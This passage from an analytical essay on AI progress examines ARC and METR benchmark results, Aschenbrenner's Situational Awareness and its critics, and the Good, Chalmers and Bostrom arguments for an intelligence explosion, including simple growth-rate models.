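On a more sceptical reading, new methods and targeted effort beat each version in turn. Systems trained to reason at length beat version 1. For version 2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) emphasises refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. On version 3, better memory made a large difference. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies were adapting their systems to the test's particular logic.

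Claude Opus 5 is the sceptics' best example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format of version 3 became public and could have trained it on similar games, although there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on version 3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

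Sceptics can also point out that scores fell to almost nothing whenever a new version appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on versions 1 and 2 but only 7.8% on version 3. They can argue that a model with a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems would have done better on the new format. The harness and the squared penalty for extra actions partly explain the drop. ARC Prize also designs each version to be easy for people and hard for the AI of the day, so a low first score is partly due to its choice of tasks.

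Astra had not seen the hidden games, so preparation for those particular games is unlikely to explain its efficiency, but training on similar games could. Version 3 counts only the actions a model takes within a game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts what it learned beforehand. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, it would be much less efficient by Chollet's measure than its action counts suggest. The case for general ability is strong if Astra needed little such training.

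ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, which will focus on inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Uneven ability across tasks

OSWorld 2.0, which tests practical work on a computer, is a useful check on how far the improvement extends. @IT's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」発表 Codexのコーディングは前世代からどれだけ進化？* reports OpenAI's results for both models:

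| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work by typed commands) | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Astra also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol. These improvements are real, but much smaller than the 55 points Astra gained on version 3 in the Standard harness. Percentages on different tests have no common scale, so we can't tell from the gap exactly how uneven the progress was, but it is still evidence against treating an ARC score as a measure of general ability.

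Even scores on OSWorld 2.0 are comparable only if they use the same scoring method. A model that did nine tenths of every task but finished none would score 90% with partial credit and 0% without it.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' ARC scores with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher ARC scores did not reliably get higher preference scores. This does not refute ARC, because people may prefer an answer for its style, and Chollet did not design the test to predict votes. But the researchers also found that ARC results did not carry over reliably to practical tasks such as answering questions. They recommend measuring average performance over a wide range of tasks, without assuming that a single property called intelligence underlies it.

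They add that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. To capture this, they plot a model's success rate, ψ, against task difficulty, h, and define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. A model whose successes are concentrated at similar levels of difficulty has a small S and counts as more general. Taken by itself, the formula has an odd consequence. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it, S² is H³/12. Doubling H makes the model better without making it worse at anything, but lowers its generality by almost two thirds. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

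In December's results, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by thezvi, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called the model "jagged AGI". The post also quotes Anthropic's claim that the model can control robots in tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, which would be a better sign of general ability than another puzzle score. A model with jagged abilities could qualify as AGI if the definition requires human-level performance on average, but might not if it requires that level at nearly every task.

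## Aschenbrenner's trend lines to superintelligence

The best-known recent forecast based on extending AI trends is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Believing this, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He expected superintelligence soon afterwards, because automated researchers would speed up AI research.

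### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. He starts with the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 and asks how much more to expect by the end of 2027.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
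| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

About two of the orders of magnitude in the first column came within a year, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to using an entire data centre. A company can make that move only once, so Aschenbrenner bases his projection on a longer trend, in which compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. He assumes the same rate for algorithms. Together, the two trends would add four orders of magnitude in four years, or nearly five by the end of 2027, so his best guess follows from his trends. But his full range runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase, so a straight line makes his projection look much more precise than it is.

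"Unhobbling" is his word for removing limitations that stop a model from using what it has learned. Developers can let it write out its reasoning, for example, or give it tools and a longer memory. He cites results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. GPT-4's base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised this to nearly 40%.

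Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run efficiently, describes another case in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). A small open model solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, partly because it often got function names slightly wrong. Dettmers added a program that looked for the closest matching name, and the score rose to 7%. Ensuring that the model's commands always had a closing tag raised it to 14%. Neither change required additional training. Further changes brought the score to 24%, almost level with GPT-4o at the time.

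Aschenbrenner admits that it is hard to put unhobbling on the same scale as compute. His one attempt uses an experiment with the board game Hex, in which about 16 times as much test-time compute made up for having only a tenth of the training compute. If language models followed the same rule, he suggests, letting them think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute, but nobody knew whether they would. A forecaster can also credit unhobbling when progress exceeds what compute explains, and say the models are still hobbled when it falls short. This makes the count of orders of magnitude hard to test unless the forecaster also names the abilities to expect.

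### Money, power, data and chips

A trend is a good basis for a forecast only if there is a reason for it to continue. Aschenbrenner's reason is that companies were planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on larger computing clusters and were hiring more people to find better algorithms. This is a good reason to expect a few more years of growth, but it cannot support decades of it, because spending on hardware has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a budget of $1 billion becomes about $98 billion after five years and $9.5 trillion after ten.

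The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), agreed with Aschenbrenner that AI would soon outsmart people but disagreed about what would follow. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, while a typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt. He thought natural gas could supply the 100 gigawatts, with about 1,200 new wells. Hossenfelder replied that a company cannot build a computing cluster that large without expanding the production of every component, and that people have to approve plans and move materials. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years on just the plan for its next collider.

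Hossenfelder's objection is strong against a 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030 and the self-replicating robot factories that Aschenbrenner imagined would follow, but much weaker against his forecast for 2027, which needs far less power. Genewein and colleagues think that investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale AI infrastructure makes it credible that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade. But a one-gigawatt site is only a hundredth of the size Hossenfelder was disputing, so building such sites does not prove her wrong.

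Aschenbrenner takes the shortage of training data more seriously than the shortage of power. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can reuse text, but he cites research that found almost no benefit after 16 repetitions. Sixteen passes through 30 trillion tokens make 480 trillion, or 32 times Llama 3's training data. If developers increase model size and data equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, that is enough data for roughly a thousand times the compute, which would just cover the two to three orders of magnitude he expects. But a model learns less from each repetition, so the real limit comes sooner.

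Aschenbrenner answers that models could learn from practice, as AlphaGo did. Trent Kannegieter replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear winner, and that a talk Aschenbrenner cited makes the same point. Hossenfelder added that no algorithm can learn what its data does not contain, such as properties of physical objects that video does not show. Reinforcement learning has since partly solved the problem for tasks whose results a computer can check, but both objections still stand for other work.

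Dettmers argues from physics in another essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). A chip has to move data to where it calculates, and he argues that the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but do much less to help move data. He writes that engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units to a chip but could not supply them with data fast enough. By his account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-off changes that have now run out, such as storing numbers with 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Since steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more calculation, and better chips no longer provide it cheaply, he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

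Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software. Fu argues that developers use current chips very inefficiently and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, however, that gain would equal only one year's growth.

Dettmers's argument also depends on hardware mattering more than it does in recent estimates. Using the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give, a complete halt in chip improvement would reduce the yearly growth of effective compute from a factor of about 11 to

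2.5 × 3 = 7.5

as long as spending and algorithms kept improving at the same rates. Dettmers is right that this would make progress much more expensive, but it would not end it within a year or two. He also defines AGI to include physical work, which Aschenbrenner leaves out, so some of his arguments against AGI do not apply to Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### Where an S-curve levels off

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, makes a more general objection. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they reach the edge. All exponential growth meets some limit, the essay argues, and a single limit is enough to end it. Growth that slows down smoothly often follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

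y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, t is time and m is the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so someone with only this early data can measure r but not K. Doubling the ceiling and making the midpoint one doubling time later gives practically the same early data. A ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by only about ten doubling times.

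The growth will end, but the early curve does not show where. The essay places the limit near human knowledge, because AI learns mainly from what people have written. A commenter replies that better learning methods must be possible, because people need far less data than current systems do. The commenter also expects an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human ability. To choose between these views, we need evidence about what specifically limits the growth.

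### The preschooler and the high-school student

Aschenbrenner translates effective compute into ability by comparing models with children. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could produce a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He compares GPT-3 to a child in elementary school because it could do simple arithmetic and write short stories. He compares GPT-4 to a smart high-school student because it could write programs and beat most high-school students on their exams. He reasons that after another jump of the same size, models will probably outperform people with doctorates.

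Kannegieter rejects the comparison because models do not acquire abilities in the same order as humans. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few high-school students could do. But nearly all high-school students can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. Someone who knows that a student has passed a calculus exam can safely assume that she can count and follow instructions. We can infer much less about a model from the same result, because its other abilities may be far above or far below those of a student with that score.

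School years would be a poor scale even if models did develop like children. If a preschooler is four years old and a high-school student is seventeen, models covered thirteen years of childhood in four years, which is close to Aschenbrenner's own estimate that AI develops about three times as fast as a child. At that rate, four more years would produce the equivalent of a thirty-year-old. But people gain much less reasoning ability between seventeen and thirty than between four and seventeen, and most of what they gain is knowledge and experience. People don't become superintelligent after thirty either. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that the next five orders of magnitude would take a model far beyond human experts.

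Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison "difficult and flawed", and his forecast does not strictly need it. He defines AGI as a system that could fully automate the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Researchers can test for that directly by giving models such work.

### Time horizons to late 2026

METR's time horizon comes closest to such a test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the time a human needs, one way to write the model's chance of success is

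p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models often finish much faster than people. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

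The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fall within the earlier margins of error. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, researchers have to extend the curve beyond their data to find the 50% point, and one or two results can then change the estimate substantially.

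In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued from Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would grow about 22-fold by the end of 2027, to roughly five months of human work. Aschenbrenner's forecast of agents that could work on a project independently for weeks is on course for well-specified software tasks.

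The update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth doing. It also supports Kannegieter's objection to the school comparison. We would expect a person who can complete a week of expert programming to make at least some useful proposals, even if she is a poor judge of research ideas.

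The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. Real tasks are messier, and the ones AI could complete were far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But Aschenbrenner predicted a worker that a company could "drop in" to its existing jobs, so data on real jobs tests his forecast better than METR's tidy tasks do.

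### Compute or new methods?

More progress than expected would not necessarily vindicate counting orders of magnitude, because the progress might have another cause. METR investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

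Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR warned that the index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

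These results concern the acceleration, and the underlying growth may still depend heavily on compute, which kept increasing throughout. But if METR is right, someone who had extended only the compute trend would have missed about half of Anthropic's recent progress. Aschenbrenner did better because he also expected gains from algorithms and unhobbling. He listed things that 2024 models could not do, including using a computer, thinking before they answered and working on long projects. Models have since improved at all three, and much of the improvement came from further training and better supporting software.

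Reinforcement learning combines new methods with more compute, so it is hard to assign to either. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the website LessWrong, attributes the recent growth of time horizons partly to reinforcement learning and explains why the effect may not last. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half the compute, the same tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027.

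That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the rate the post gave for the period before the slowdown. Yet according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training already rival text prediction in compute, which is roughly the point at which the post expected growth to slow. The prediction may still come true in 2027, but the delay suggests that better methods, or the use of AI in research, have been making up for having less room to expand those stages.

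Small amounts of computing power can also produce strong results. Dettmers and his colleagues started with 32 chips and developed a way to adapt a coding model to a company's private software within a few chip-days. On that software, the adapted model can match or beat the larger model whose work it learned from. But somebody first had to train the larger model, so the example shows only that spreading an existing ability can take little computing power.

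### Forecasts of a wall

Some predictions by Aschenbrenner's critics have been less accurate than his. Kannegieter wrote in 2024 that language models could not reason. He cited the best score on ARC, 43% against a human average of 84%, to show that researchers were not running out of tests. Two years later Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same version of the test. Preparing models for the test may explain part of the rise, but he had chosen ARC to measure reasoning that went beyond training. His doubt about tasks without a clear score has held up much better, as METR's judgement tasks show.

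In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the technology unreliable and expected it to remain so. He had said much the same within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Growing time horizons do not refute him, because a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. GPT-5's results also show that a model can fail every attempt at one task and succeed every time at another of similar length. But evidence that models are unreliable is not evidence that scaling has stopped working, since models became able to complete much longer tasks while remaining unreliable on the longest ones.

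Aschenbrenner uses as an epigraph a line from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that summed up the optimism about scaling: "The models, they just want to learn." By late 2025, Sutskever's emphasis had changed. *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold* (Whatcott, 2025) quotes him as doubting that a hundred times more scale would transform AI and saying that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". METR's finding that compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic fits his later view well. Sutskever did not predict that progress would stop, so the rapid progress of 2026 is not evidence against that view.

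Dettmers predicted one or two more years of scaling, which, counted from December 2025, would end between December 2026 and December 2027. He also thought that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau. The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that there was a general plateau that year, at least on tasks that a computer can check. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, but METR was not confident about this and changed its mind several times during the investigation. Dettmers also warned that better research might matter more than scale, which would make expensive hardware a burden. That could be true even if progress doesn't plateau.

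Both sides also cite the other side's past mistakes. Aschenbrenner notes that professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best models solved about 5% of them in 2021 and 50% a year later. He concludes that nobody should ever bet against deep learning. Hossenfelder lists predictions that were too optimistic. In 1960 Herbert Simon thought machines might do any human work within twenty years, and in the 1970s Marvin Minsky expected human-level intelligence within a few years. She concludes that researchers overestimate how fast the world can change.

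Each list contains only cases chosen because one side got them wrong, so neither shows how often such forecasts fail. The forecasters who underestimated MATH were predicting a test score, while Simon and Minsky were predicting machines that could do everything people do. Together, the two records suggest that models will pass the next benchmark sooner than sceptics think, but that automating whole jobs will take longer than enthusiasts think. METR's week-long software tasks and its useless AI-designed tests are consistent with that pattern. Aschenbrenner's deadline for automating an AI researcher's whole job is the end of 2027.

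## Good's and Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner's last step, from automated researchers to superintelligence, is much older than language models. I. J. Good published a version of it in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers set it out premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). Both argue that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same. Computing power might help to produce the first such machine, but after that the growth would come from machines improving machines. Chalmers thought that software was the main obstacle to human-level AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

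### Good's premises

By an "ultraintelligent machine" Good meant one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. If one existed, he wrote, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". With the fourth premise, which he left unstated, his argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
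3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could and would design another that is better again, by a margin that does not dwindle away.
5. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than any that people can build would also be better than that first one. But the fourth premise does not follow from the others, because the first machine might find only one improvement, or a series of improvements too small to matter. The argument is valid with this premise, but the premise needs evidence, and Good did not show enough to justify the word "unquestionably".

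In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who asked about a "superteacher", someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so by the same reasoning a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Defenders of Good's argument therefore need a reason to think that designing AI is different from teaching.

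### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument is:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, a shortage of resources, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. His conclusion is therefore about what would happen without defeaters, so a successful ban on AI research would not refute it.

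To support the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can improve. Biological reproduction is not such a method, because although it creates human-level intelligence, nobody knows how to make it produce steadily more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer might also stop at the human level, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. But he thinks that if people create AI by machine learning, they will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm or train the system further.

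The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of

1.1ⁿ

which passes 100 at the 49th generation and has no upper limit. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, the total after any number of generations stays below

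1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so the machines never become even a quarter more intelligent than the first. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). A system could improve itself infinitely often, he argued, and still never double its intelligence.

Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the gains compound without limit, but the first doubling takes about 620 generations. "Diminishing returns" can mean a hard limit, growth too slow for anyone to notice, or growth only a little slower than before, so a critic who predicts them has to say how fast they diminish.

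The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already required every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. This answers the objection that his reasoning is invalid, but it does not show that real machines would keep improving by that amount. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for superintelligence. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

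Chalmers also doesn't need the full thesis. It would be enough for it to hold for one type of AI system over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. A 10% gain in each of a hundred generations would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. Returns must eventually diminish, if only because of the laws of physics, but this is an objection to Chalmers's argument only if they diminish before machines reach superintelligence.

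### Three kinds of growth

Chalmers's generations could each take a day or a decade. To describe the speed of an explosion, theorists often write an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level of intelligence, I:

dI/dt = kI^p

The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent p determines how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If we count the starting level as 1, the solution is

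I = e^(kt) for p = 1

I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)) for any other p

When p is greater than 1, the expression in brackets falls to zero at t = 1 / ((p − 1)k), and I becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this type of curve hyperbolic. The table shows what happens if intelligence initially grows at 10% a year.

| p | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to become infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
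| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 612 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 69 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 19.4 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9.99 years | 10 years |

At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. At p = 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The first doubling takes between five and about eight years in all four cases, but the times to a thousandfold increase differ enormously. We could therefore infer little from early progress about which curve we were on.

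The exponent also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly, just as chess programs' Elo ratings rose linearly while their odds of winning grew exponentially. Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when intelligence becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But hyperbolic growth is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

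### Why nobody expects infinity

In practice, hyperbolic growth has to stop before it reaches infinity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth to a hyperbola and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

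Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on hyperbolic models believes growth would become infinite. Defenders of these models claim only that a hyperbola might describe part of the growth better than an exponential, though that part could still include a huge increase in ability.

Ord also shows that the infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new version. If every round of improvement takes at least a minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Growth can become infinite in a finite period only if the time per round, which Ord calls the generation time, falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into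 that period. He thinks this is highly unlikely.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, but it makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

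If every doubling takes at least a month, speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows a thousandfold in about four years and four months. If every doubling takes at least a year, the same growth takes eleven years. An explosion is therefore possible even if speed cannot become infinite, and how dramatic it is depends largely on the shortest possible generation time.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent. The two could happen together. If each of Solomonoff's generations were also 10% more intelligent than the last, ten generations would produce a machine about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent.

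### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the speed of an explosion depends on a ratio, which Thorstad gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. If a system designs its own improvements and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I, then constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth (p = 1). Bostrom also considered the case where recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Dividing optimization power by recalcitrance then gives a growth rate proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic (p = 2).

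According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom thought the change to superintelligence would very likely take between minutes and a few years. Thorstad replies that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that Bostrom's defence of low recalcitrance mostly lists plausible ways to improve AI, such as better hardware or more data. None of these examples shows that improvement would continue over several orders of magnitude.

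This is a fair demand to make of a forecast measured in months. It has less force against Chalmers, who allows decades for each of his last two steps and centuries for the first. Thorstad says that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for what most people mean by an intelligence explosion, but it would be fast enough for Chalmers.

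### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad's main evidence against rapid growth is that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and those left are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

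Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. Bostrom supported his assumption of falling recalcitrance by suggesting that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into chip research. Bostrom was therefore wrong that design effort stayed roughly constant, and Thorstad concludes that the corrected history would not support even exponential growth.

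For the chips themselves, this conclusion does not follow. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014 and grew about three-million-fold. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold over the same period, or by about 14% from each doubling to the next:

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

Suppose that computers do the research themselves and that doubling their capacity doubles the research they can do. Each doubling requires 14% more work than the one before, but with twice the research capacity it takes only 1.14/2, or 57%, of the time. Because 18 is about three million raised to the power 0.19, correcting Bostrom's mistake lowers p from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still hyperbolic. Although the effort per doubling rose, recalcitrance, which is the effort per unit of capacity, fell more than 100,000-fold.

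Thorstad's second answer is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. This is a good reason not to read Bostrom's formula as a forecast of intelligence. However, a company with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if each copy is no cleverer. More hardware could therefore increase the amount of research without making any single system more intelligent. But the copies might not be able to speed up the factories and experiments that chip research needs.

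Recent models avoid the factories by holding the number of chips fixed and considering only software. Ord describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which adapts a standard theory of economic growth. A is the efficiency of AI software, C is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of AI research labour, which equals C × A. Efficiency then grows according to

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

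where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas become harder to find. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates towards infinity if λ is greater than β and is slower than exponential if λ is less than β. For example, if λ is 0.6, p is 1.3 when β is 0.3 and 0.7 when β is 0.9. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in the first case the growing number of AI researchers more than compensates.

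Thorstad notes that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves. In an intelligence explosion the amount of research would grow, so his evidence alone cannot show that the process would slow down. It does refute the assumption that improvements will stay equally easy, and it makes the size of β relative to λ an empirical question. If improving AI is more like developing drugs than shrinking transistors, and each small advance takes far more work than the last, extra researchers might not be enough to prevent a slowdown.

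The software model also does not establish Good's conclusion because, as Ord points out, it describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not intelligence. A million copies of a competent researcher might do an enormous amount of work without producing anything cleverer than themselves. Ord considers the model a lower limit because such a workforce could also try to make its successors more intelligent, but this assumes that the workforce would know how.

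### The Turing example

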